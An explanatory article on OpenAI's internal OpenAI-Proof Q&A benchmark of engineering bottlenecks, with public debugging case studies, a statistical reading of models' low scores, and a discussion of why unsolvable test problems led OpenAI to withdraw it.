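# Can frontier AI models solve the engineering problems that delay an AI laboratory for a day?

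## What is an engineering bottleneck in AI research, and why test models on one?

In AI research, an engineering bottleneck is a technical problem that holds up a project until someone finds its cause. For example, a training job may drop to half its speed for no known reason, or a new model may score below the old one even though every planned change looked good in advance. The repair may take only a few lines of code, but most of the time goes into finding where they belong.

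Such problems are common at any laboratory that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported its models' results on OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), a set of 20 such problems from inside the company, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

### Training runs and what they leave behind

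A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions were by averaging −log p over the tokens in the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be about 0.69 if p were always one half, and zero if p were always 1. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss (together, these values are the gradient), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and takes the next batch. Each cycle is called a step, and a training run can consist of millions of steps.

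Training a large language model on a single chip would take too long. SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), that took nearly a month on 384 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). Engineers split the data, and often the model too, across the GPUs, so a training run also depends on a lot of code to move the pieces between GPUs and recombine them.

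During the run, engineers watch the loss, which should fall; the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient and should not jump; and throughput, the number of tokens the system processes per second. Hugging Face expected a throughput of 13,500 to 14,000. This must be a per-GPU figure, since at that rate 384 GPUs need about 24 days to process 11 trillion tokens. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and engineers run evaluations on it. These are tests with known answers, covering areas such as knowledge and reasoning.

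A run leaves behind files called run artifacts: logs, recorded metrics, checkpoints, and the configuration that specified the run's settings. After something has gone wrong, an investigator has these files and the code to work from.

### Why a bug that does not crash is hard to find

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, gives three examples of the problems in OpenAI's test. An unexpected performance regression means that something that used to work well has become slower or less accurate. An anomalous training metric is a curve that looks wrong, such as a sudden jump in the gradient norm. A subtle implementation bug is code that does not compute quite what its author intended. The first two are symptoms and the third is a cause, so a single fault could easily fit all three descriptions.

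Many of these problems are hard because the program keeps running. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which end in an obvious failure such as an error message or a program that hangs, from silent bugs, which produce wrong behaviour and no error. Silent bugs are common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check newly released models before its teams train them. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. The paper also cites an older study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which gave incorrect results without a crash. That percentage is probably lower than the real share, because bugs that go unnoticed don't get fixed and so weren't in the study.

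The loss would still fall if the data pipeline were delivering the wrong tokens, because a falling loss shows only that the model is learning to predict the tokens it receives. Inspecting the model on its own does not help much either. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 18 silent training errors from a public collection and finds that a tool that tests only the model could not catch 15 of them, because they were in the training loop, the data loading, the communication between GPUs, or the compiler. Eighteen is a small sample, but mature software has such faults too. *TTrace* (2025) reports three previously unknown silent bugs in the stable releases of two widely used training libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

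*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ByteDance. More than 3,000 steps into a training run on about a thousand GPUs, an unusual gradient norm triggered an alert. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, switching settings and swapping components without finding the cause. It was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The fault was in one small routine and corrupted a few rows of numbers, only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At the first step where the faulty run differed from a correct one, the loss was off by about 0.00001, on a value between 4 and 5.

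Nobody would see a small numerical error on a chart of the loss, because the loss averages over millions of operations. The loss also varies slightly in healthy runs, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. By the time the curve visibly changes, the bad numbers have spread to most of the GPUs, and the original fault may be thousands of operations back. Testing an idea about the cause often means running the job again on a cluster that other people are waiting to use.

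A day is therefore not an outlandish amount of time to lose. Wen and colleagues cite figures from one production platform, where engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure that had been escalated to them; about two in five of these diagnoses (41.9%) ran past the 24-hour mark. (Those are failures that someone had already passed up the line, so the easy ones are missing from the average.)

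### A public case: the SmolLM3 run

OpenAI keeps its 20 problems secret, which helps keep the answers out of models' training data but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the problems are. A public example has to be used instead, and Hugging Face has described the development of SmolLM3 in unusual detail, including the mistakes.

The team had tested its design in many smaller trial runs before it launched the full one, but throughput collapsed within hours of the launch. Unlike the trials, the full run had a much larger dataset and many more planned steps, and the hardware may have been failing under the sustained load. Neither dataset size nor step count should affect speed, so the engineers suspected the hardware. At first the evidence supported this. The big drop coincided with slow disk reads, which occurred because the shared storage system was nearly full and had started to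 evict parts of the dataset mid-run. The engineers copied the data onto each machine's own disks, but the drops continued and were sharper than before.

The team still suspected the hardware, so they ran the job on a single machine. Throughput dropped in the same way whichever machine they chose. This ruled out the hardware and left the number of steps, which had seemed irrelevant. When they cut the planned steps from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. The dataloader, the component that supplies text to the model, was causing them by building one giant index that grew with the number of steps. The team swapped in the dataloader from its previous project, and throughput recovered. But the loss became noisier because the replacement read long documents straight through, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and launched again.

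SmolLM3's training run looked fine for two days. At around 1 trillion tokens, evaluations showed the model doing worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same point, even though SmolLM2 was smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters. The loss was still falling and the logs showed no sign of a fault, but the scores were rising too slowly. The team noticed because it had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints and could compare the two models.

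The engineers listed the differences between the two projects and crossed out everything they had already tested. The most obvious remaining difference was tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each of the model's layers across GPUs, here two. They had not suspected it because their trial runs had also used it and had given sensible results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the new setup with and without the split, and the split version came out worse. They then compared the two models' weights and found the cause. Both GPUs in a pair were starting from the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random initial weights, so the two halves began with correlated values instead of independent ones. The fix was to add each GPU's position in the pair to the seed.

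The team threw away 1 trillion tokens of training and started over. Yet it had found and fixed the bug within a day of seeing the bad scores, which Hugging Face attributes to having already validated nearly everything else. OpenAI says that each of its problems took a team more than a day to solve. By that standard, the seed bug would have been too easy to include among them, even though it lost the team two days on 384 GPUs. The team needed two new training runs to know where to look for the bug, though a sharp reader might have spotted the seed in the code.

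Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a messier search. It concerns faults in the systems that deliver the finished Claude models to users, so it is a step further from OpenAI's research problems. Three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025, with different symptoms on different hardware. The company's evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The history of one bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable next token on one type of chip, and they put in a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. Switching on debugging tools could change the deeper bug's symptoms.

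### Agents, containers and scores

Testing a model on a problem like this requires giving it roughly what an engineer would have. The model works as an agent. It issues a command, such as one to search a log or open a code file, and a program runs the command and returns the output. The model reads the output and chooses its next command, repeating this until it gives a final answer. The agent works inside a container, a closed-off software environment with its own files and fixed library versions, so that each attempt starts from the same state and the agent's commands should not affect anything outside. In OPQA, the container holds code and run artifacts, and the agent has to diagnose the problem and explain it.

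The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers often make several attempts at each problem and average them. With n problems and k attempts at each, of which the model gets cᵢ right on problem i,

pass@1 = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ / k).

Suppose a model gets four attempts at each of ten problems, and it solves one problem every time, another once, and the rest never. Its pass@1 is (4/4 + 1/4)/10, or 12.5%. The term "solve rate" is looser. It can also mean the share of attempts that the grader accepts, or it can mean the share of problems solved at least once, which is 20% here. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the second kind of scoring in its hacking exercises, where a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. Pass@1 is the better measure for diagnosis, because an engineer who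 receives four different explanations, one of them correct, still has to find out which one it is.

### Why laboratories test this

Research engineers build the next model, and part of their job is finding the causes of engineering problems. An AI system that could do the whole job could run in many copies at once and speed up the development of its successors, which might do the job even better. OpenAI calls this AI self-improvement, and it is one of the dangers the company checks for before a release. Its "High" threshold is the level of a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI says a key goal of its self-improvement tests is to measure whether and when models can automate that job.

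OpenAI gives two reasons for paying particular attention to debugging, in connection with a second test built on bugs from its own research experiments. First, bugs waste computation and lengthen the time it takes to test a hypothesis, so faster debugging would mean faster research. Second, many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure, which suits a language model. OpenAI therefore expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of progress in research ability generally. This second argument is a conjecture, but if it is right, models should become good at debugging before they become good at the rest of AI research.

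A bug hunt that OpenAI has published shows how a model can do part of this work. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) recounts a series of baffling crashes in a data service behind ChatGPT. Engineers spent days dissecting individual crashes, but neither they nor ChatGPT could find a hypothesis that fitted the evidence. They then had ChatGPT write a script to classify every crash from the previous year, which no one had the patience to do by hand. The sorted data showed at once that there were two unrelated faults, one in a physical machine and the other an 18-year-old race condition in a widely used library. According to Bronson, the engineers themselves decided to stop studying single crashes and look at all of them together, which he calls the key shift.

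## How did OpenAI test models on its own bottlenecks, and what did they score?

Almost everything publicly known about the design of OPQA comes from one paragraph in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI repeated that paragraph nearly word for word in at least six later cards. The reported scores are all below 10% and rest on very few successes, so it is easy to read too much into which model scored highest.

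### How the test works

Each of the 20 problems had held up a major project and taken a team more than a day, and OpenAI says some also affected the outcome of a large training run or a launch. The name "OpenAI-proof" seems to copy GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions described as "Google-proof" because a web search is little help. "OpenAI-proof" is a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI did eventually solve the problems.

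OpenAI's test set leaves out problems the company never solved, because there would be no answers to grade against, and problems it fixed within a day. The bug that Anthropic's engineers worked around in December 2024 could not have been used in such a test until someone found the deeper fault months later. OpenAI does not say how many of its bottlenecks met both conditions or how it chose 20 of them.

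According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model works from historical code, logs and experiment data, so it gets a record of something that has already gone wrong. OpenAI says that agents get a GPU in MLE-Bench, a test that uses old data-science competitions, but it mentions none for OPQA. Without a GPU, the model cannot train a smaller model twice with one setting changed, as Hugging Face's engineers did with SmolLM3.

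The model only has to explain the cause of the problem, not fix it. An explanation can't be checked by running it, so a person or another model has to compare it with the cause that OpenAI's team found. In another of OpenAI's self-improvement tests, by contrast, the agent edits code in one of the company's repositories, and a hidden test program checks whether the change works.

The scores depend heavily on how strict that comparison is. If the SmolLM3 seed bug were in the set, an answer that named the shared random seed would pass. Graders could reasonably disagree about an answer that blamed tensor parallelism and suggested checking the weight initialization, which would save an engineer most of the search without naming the fault. When a model solves only a few percent of the problems, a handful of such answers could double its score, and OpenAI has published no rule for grading them.

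### What OpenAI leaves out

On grading, OpenAI says only that each solution gets a pass@1 grade. It gives more detail about other tests in the same series of cards. The table lists the details missing for OPQA and gives an example of a test for which OpenAI provides them.

| Missing for OPQA | Supplied for another test |
|---|---|
| Grading rubric | PaperBench (replicating AI research papers): 8,316 separately graded tasks |
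| Who or what does the grading | Long-form questions on biological threats: an OpenAI model, checked against a biosecurity expert |
| Attempts per problem | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues): four |
| Time or token budget | MLE-Bench: 24 hours |
| Human baseline | TroubleshootingBench (errors in laboratory protocols): 12 experts with PhDs |
| Score that would cause concern | Predicting which proteins bind to a target: 50% |

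OpenAI uses the label pass@1 for scores based on different numbers of attempts. In the GPT-5 card, it means an average over four attempts on SWE-bench Verified but a single attempt on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, it means an average over three attempts at breaking into web applications.

The missing budget could matter a good deal because command output fills up a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on hacking exercises, it found that verbose logs easily used up the window, and it let the model continue through as many as ten windows in a row. OPQA problems also involve a lot of log reading, but OpenAI does not say whether the model got the same allowance there. OpenAI did run GPT-5's self-improvement tests at the model's maximum verbosity, above the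 highest setting then available to customers, so the verbosity setting did not hold GPT-5 back. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI calls its evaluation results a lower bound and says that longer runs or different software around the model might reveal more capability.

The scores are hard to interpret mainly because there is no human baseline. OpenAI reports how long its teams took, which is useful, but they were not working under test conditions. They could presumably ask the person who wrote the code, look at the live system and run new experiments. A proper baseline would give engineers who had never seen the problem the same container, the same files and a fixed amount of time. OpenAI did something similar in biology, where it gave TroubleshootingBench questions to PhD scientists and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its reference point for models.

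OPQA includes only problems that took the original team more than a day, so those teams had solved 0 of the 20 after one day, and all 20 eventually. Neither number is a fair target for a model. A new team might well solve some of them in a day, because choosing problems by how long they took favours cases in which the first team was unlucky. Some teams probably lost time through bad luck, such as a plausible first suspicion that turned out to be wrong, and a second team would not necessarily repeat the mistake. Hugging Face's engineers lost time this way when they suspected the hardware.

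### A day's delay is not a day's work

We can't tell how many hours of skilled work went into a solution from how long the project was delayed or how long the team took to find the answer.

Two problems that could both be described as holding a project up for about a day or more can take very different amounts of labour to solve. Suppose a training run slows down on Monday morning. One engineer looks at the logs for two hours, starts a comparison run that takes 20 hours, and recognises the cause within an hour on Tuesday. The project has lost most of a day, but the engineer has worked on the problem for only three hours. If five engineers instead worked eight hours a day for three days before one of them found the cause, the problem would take 120 hours of labour, 40 times as much.

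This matters for comparisons with time horizons, which do use working time. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to OpenAI, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. This means GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on METR's tasks that take a skilled person that long. OpenAI gives a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

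Both models failed more often than they succeeded, as expected if a typical OPQA problem took at least eight hours of one person's work. But problems that involved a lot of waiting might have taken less work and fallen within METR's range. OpenAI has not published the working hours, so outsiders cannot place the 20 problems on METR's scale, and labeling them "24-hour tasks" or even "8-hour tasks" would be a mistake.

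### The published scores

OpenAI states at most one OPQA score in the text of each card, that of the leading model. It describes the others with phrases like "on par" or implies that they scored no higher. The table draws on five cards. "Codex" marks models OpenAI built for programming, and "Thinking" marks general models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Score on OPQA | Source and card date |
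|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2% | OpenAI, August 2025 |
| Models compared with GPT-5 Thinking | no higher than 2% | OpenAI, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 8% | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | no higher than 8% | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | no higher than 8.33% | OpenAI, March 2026 |
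| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% (secondary source) | thezvi, on the April 2026 card |

The 1.7% score has weaker support than the others. *GPT 5.5*, a review of the April card by the blogger thezvi, reports a regression from 5.8% to 1.7%. The 5.8% is GPT-5.3-Codex's score, not GPT-5.4's, although most of the review compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex as the best of the three models it compared. The third was probably GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would then also have scored no higher than 5.8%.

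The scores in different cards are consistent. In the GPT-5.2-Codex card, OpenAI describes the model as on par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which matches their scores of 8.33% and a rounded 8%. In February 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, and two months later it reported GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 5.8%. The scores may agree only because OpenAI copied old results into new cards instead of repeating the tests.

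### Probably six attempts at each problem

The scores in the table are probably averages over several attempts at each problem, which is how OpenAI computes pass@1 elsewhere. A single pass-or-fail attempt at each of the 20 problems would give a multiple of 5%, and none of the scores is one. GPT-5's 2% equals 0.4 of a problem, GPT-5.3-Codex's 5.8% about 1.17 problems, and GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% about 1.67. Partial credit could also explain these fractions.

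The 5.8% score suggests that each problem got at least six attempts. If all 20 problems got the same number of attempts, k, the score must be a whole number of successes divided by 20k. No k from 1 to 5 gives 5.8%. Five attempts per problem, for example, would make 100 in total, so the nearest possible scores would be 5% and 6%. Six attempts per problem would make 120, and 7/120 is 5.83%.

The other figures also fit 120 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% is 10/120, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 8% is the same fraction rounded to a whole percent. GPT-5.5's 1.7% and GPT-5's 2% both match 2/120, or 1.67%, after rounding. The fit across all five figures slightly supports the secondhand 1.7%.

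Six attempts per problem is an inference, since twelve or eighteen would fit the same figures. The calculation also assumes that all 20 problems counted. If OpenAI had left out eight that would not run, without saying so, one success in the remaining 12 would also come to 8.33%. But six attempts per problem is the simplest reading, and it would mean 31 successes in 600 attempts across the five scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, would have got exactly the same result.

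### How uncertain is a score on 20 problems?

A score's uncertainty can mean how much the score would change if the model tried the same 20 problems again, or how far it might be from the model's score on OpenAI's bottlenecks in general, of which these 20 are a sample. People who quote the scores as evidence about AI research usually have the second kind in mind, which is much larger.

Take the simplest case, in which a model tries each of 20 problems once and solves one. Its score is 5%. Let p be the share of problems it would solve in a very large set of the same kind. An exact 95% interval (statisticians call this version Clopper–Pearson) keeps every value of p that does not make the result too surprising, and draws the line at a 2.5% chance on each side. At the upper end, the chance of solving one problem or none is

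(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹,

which falls to 2.5% when p is about 24.9%. At the lower end, the chance of solving at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.13%. So one success in 20 is compatible with a model that solves one such problem in 800 and with a model that solves one in four. Even a score of zero would leave room for a true rate of nearly 17%.

Repeated attempts reduce the uncertainty in the scores, but by less than the same number of independent attempts would. If the 120 attempts were independent, 7 successes would give an interval of roughly 2% to 12%, and 10 successes roughly 4% to 15%. But the six attempts at each problem share whatever makes that problem easy or hard. A model that has solved a problem in all five of its first attempts will probably solve it again, so a sixth success adds little information about other problems.

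The uncertainty in GPT-5.2-Codex's score depends heavily on how its successes were spread across the 20 problems. Its score of 8.33%, equivalent to 10 successes in 120 attempts, could have come from solving one problem on all six attempts and another on four, or from solving ten problems once each. A standard error that allows for the grouping of attempts by problem is s/√20, where s is the standard deviation of the 20 per-problem solve rates. It is 5.9 percentage points in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

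In the first case, an engineer could learn which two kinds of problem the model reliably solves and hand those over. In the second, the model has some chance of solving each problem in half the set, but any particular answer is probably wrong. OpenAI gives only one average per model, so readers can't tell which case is true. If the first is, removing the easiest problem from the set would cut the score from 8.3% to 3.5%.

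Even the wider intervals assume that the 20 problems are a random sample. They may not be, because a bottleneck could be included only if OpenAI's staff remembered it, still had the files and could package them. Testing more models on the same problems tells us more about the models, but it doesn't make the sample larger or more representative.

### What the order of the models shows

In order of release, the models seem to improve and then get worse. Their scores rise from 2% to 8%, stay there, then fall to 5.8% and 1.7%. If each score is based on 120 attempts, the models succeeded 2, 10, 10, 7 and 2 times.

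The drop from 10 to 7 is too small to show that one model is better than the other. Even if all attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. A single problem could account for the whole gap if one model solved it in all six attempts and the other in three. Detecting a true difference between 8.33% and 5.83% with 80% probability would take about 1,650 independent attempts per model.

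The drop thezvi reports, from 7 successes to 2, looks worse but could also be due to chance. Equally capable models would produce a gap of that size about 17% of the time, again on the generous assumption of independence. GPT-5.5 did not get worse at related tasks. OpenAI reports that it scored slightly above the comparison models on edits to the company's own code, and thezvi reports that its MLE-Bench score rose from 23% to 37%. GPT-5.5 could have improved at both and become worse at finding root causes, but a difference of five successes is weak evidence for that.

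The rise from 2 successes to 10 is the change most likely to be real. If attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. A plausible reason for the rise is that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained from the start to work across several context windows, using a process called compaction. This should help with a container full of logs, and OpenAI credits compaction with part of GPT-5.2-Codex's strong results on long hacking exercises. In every later card whose text names a leader, it is a Codex model.

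I would not rate this much higher than "probable", which is the only verdict worth defending if each pair of models needed a single one.

The eight extra successes could still come from only two problems, and a comparison chosen after the results are known is more likely to be a fluke than one chosen in advance. The leaders' scores are probably slightly too high too, since the top model in a close field usually got there partly by luck.

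The low overall level of the scores is more certain than the models' ranking. Up to April 2026, the best model succeeded in about one attempt in twelve, and no model in these cards came close to solving a fifth of the problems. The test itself may partly explain the low scores. OpenAI dropped it in July 2026 after concluding that some problems could not be solved under the test's conditions.

OpenAI itself relied on the level of OPQA scores, along with other tests, to rule out High capability in self-improvement. In the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it used only one other test for that purpose. This argument holds only if the model scores well below a good mid-career research engineer working in the same container, and OpenAI has never published a score for such an engineer.

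## Could the problems be solved at all under test conditions?

OpenAI withdrew OPQA in July 2026 because a review found that some of its problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains this only briefly. It also reports that Monorepo-Bench, an internal test, was becoming saturated, meaning that models were getting too close to the top score.

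Two months later, OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI does not say in either card how many of the 20 problems were unsolvable, who reviewed them, or what the old scores would be without the unsolvable ones. The Astra card's change log runs to 29 September and includes a correction to a misconfigured health test, but it has no entry on OPQA. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, and OPQA is not among the five self-improvement tests that thezvi lists from that card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI could easily publish the number of unsolvable problems, since it would reveal nothing about the problems themselves.

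### How a solved problem can become unsolvable

OpenAI's own teams solved all 20 problems, so the test must lack something they had in the original investigations. OpenAI has not said what, so the explanations here are guesses based on how engineers solved the public cases.

A problem may be impossible to solve in a test because a necessary file is missing. Hugging Face's engineers noticed that SmolLM3 was learning too slowly by comparing it with checkpoints they had kept from the previous model. A container with only the SmolLM3 run would show a falling loss, clean logs and no sign of a fault. Whoever packages such a problem months later has to know which files mattered, and some of them may no longer exist.

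The model may also need an experiment it can't run. In the ByteDance case, nobody could have seen the first tiny error in the loss without a correct run to compare against. If the saved logs covered only the faulty run, a model could reasonably list a race condition as one of several possible causes, but it couldn't determine which was the real one.

The container also lacks anything that colleagues know but nobody wrote down. An engineer may remember, for example, that someone upgraded a library on Tuesday, or that one rack of machines had been unreliable all month.

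Finally, the answer key may be wrong, or so narrow that it rejects a valid explanation. If someone had turned Anthropic's dropped-token bug into a test question before the engineers found the deeper fault, the key would have named the wrong cause, and a model that found the right one would have failed.

### Correcting the scores

Suppose that u of the 20 problems are unsolvable and that no model ever gets credit for one of them. With k attempts at each problem, a score of s means 20ks successes. All of these came from the other 20 − u problems, at which the model made k(20 − u) attempts. Its score on the solvable problems is therefore

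20ks / (k(20 − u)) = 20s / (20 − u).

The number of attempts cancels out, so the correction holds whether or not OpenAI made six attempts at each problem. The table shows three of the published scores with the correction applied.

| Model | Published score | 5 unsolvable | 10 unsolvable | 15 unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 23.3% |
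| GPT-5.5 (secondhand) | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Every score in a column grows by the same factor, so the order of the models and the ratios between their scores stay the same. But the general level of the scores rises, and that level had been the most secure part of these results.

How much the unsolvable problems matter depends on the claim. If four of the 20 problems are unsolvable, GPT-5.2-Codex's score on the rest rises to 10.4%, so it is no longer true that models solve fewer than one in ten of OpenAI's solvable bottlenecks. The claim that no model solves a fifth of them holds unless at least 12 are unsolvable. The best model would have succeeded in more than half of its attempts at solvable problems only if at least 17 were unsolvable, and "some" would be a strange word for 17 out of 20. It is therefore fairly safe to say that models up to April 2026 failed most of the solvable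 problems too.

Excluding unsound problems also shrinks the sample. One success in 20 single attempts is compatible with a true solve rate of up to 25%. If only five of the problems were sound, the same success would be compatible with a rate of up to about 72%, so the 33.3% in the last column is weak evidence of the true rate.

The formula's one weak assumption is that models never score on an unsolvable problem. If the evidence leaves three causes equally likely, a model that guesses among them will be right a third of the time. If ten problems were unsolvable and two of GPT-5.2-Codex's ten presumed successes were lucky guesses on those problems, its score on the sound problems would be 8/60, or 13.3%, instead of 16.7%.

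Unsolvable problems make a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test. With ten unsolvable problems, even a flawless engineer would score only 50%. OpenAI used low scores to help rule out High capability in self-improvement, so the published evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appeared. The conclusion may well still be right, because the corrected scores are low for most values of u.

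### What OpenAI found in two public coding tests

OpenAI has disclosed much more about faults in tests that anyone can download. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model has to write the code for past changes to real software projects. Its code counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude faulty problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 older problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made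 them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the hidden tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things beyond the task described. One of these problems comes from a change that fixed three separate issues, but the description mentions only one of them. The remaining seven had various other faults.

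Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, or less if some of the 362 problems that nobody re-examined are also faulty. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the test could measure little further progress.

Models sometimes solve problems that they shouldn't be able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, which it had seen in training. Models are less likely to have seen parts of OPQA's answers in training, because OPQA is secret.

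OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it retracted the recommendation after this audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running the code and studying failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a single whitespace character can decide whether a solution passes.

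Faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them, because some hidden tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults must have affected the top score. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% of the test is sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed many broken tasks. The number of broken tasks therefore can't simply replace u in the formula, because not all broken tasks are unsolvable.

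### Why faulty problems gather among the failures

The 59.4% figure doesn't carry over to OPQA, because it covers only the problems left after a strong model has solved most of a test, and models failed nearly all of OPQA.

Let f be the share of faulty problems in a test and p the chance that a model solves a sound one. If the model never solves a faulty one, the share of its failures that come from faulty problems is

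f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

If 10% of a test's problems are faulty and cannot be solved, a model that solves 90% of the sound problems will fail 19% of the test, and 53% of those failures will be on faulty problems. A model that solves only 10% of the sound problems will fail 91% of the test, with 11% of its failures on faulty problems. Faulty problems make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures, which is why OpenAI began its first audit with the problems that o3 kept failing.

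This shortcut doesn't work for OPQA. The best model failed about 11 of every 12 attempts, so sound and faulty problems would have looked much the same in the results. Someone had to examine the problems one by one, and for several months nobody reported doing so.

A better comparison is the share of faulty problems in a whole test, which was at least 16% for SWE-bench Verified and around 30% for SWE-bench Pro. If a similar share of OPQA's 20 problems, three to six, were unsolvable, GPT-5.2-Codex's score on the rest would be between 9.8% and 11.9%. The true share of unsolvable problems in OPQA is probably higher. A SWE-bench problem comes with the project's complete code, whereas an OPQA problem depended on a live system, its hardware and the people who ran it. OpenAI also chose the OPQA problems because they had taken a long time to solve, and the decisive clue to such problems is more likely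 to be missing from the files.

Unsolvable problems need not ruin a test if its makers are open about them. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of mathematics problems that nobody has solved yet. By its rough estimate, very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40% of them have no solution. Epoch AI also promises to update the benchmark if a problem is proved unsolvable. A similar statement about OPQA would have let readers correct the scores themselves. If the same range applied, two to eight of the 20 problems would be unsolvable, and the corrected best score would be between 9% and 14%.

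### Telling a weak model from a faulty test

The most direct check is to give each problem to engineers who haven't seen it before, under the same conditions as the model. If any of them finds the cause and can point to the evidence for it, the problem can be solved under those conditions.

Failure is harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer has an even chance of solving a sound problem in the time allowed. Three engineers would then all fail one time in eight, and five one time in 32. If the chance is only 20%, five engineers would all fail about a third of the time, so a very hard problem could easily look impossible. Putting five engineers on each of the 20 problems for an eight-hour day would take 800 hours of expensive labour, but it would also supply the human baseline that OPQA never had.

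It takes less effort to tell the model which part of the system contains the fault and see whether it then finds the cause. If it does, the evidence was in the container and the model had been looking in the wrong place. Finally, the tester can reveal the cause and ask the model to show, from the files alone, that this explanation is better than the alternatives. If neither a model nor an engineer can do that, the files probably don't contain enough evidence to identify the cause. Because a model may find "evidence" for whatever it is told, the tester should sometimes supply a false cause as a control and check that the model rejects it.

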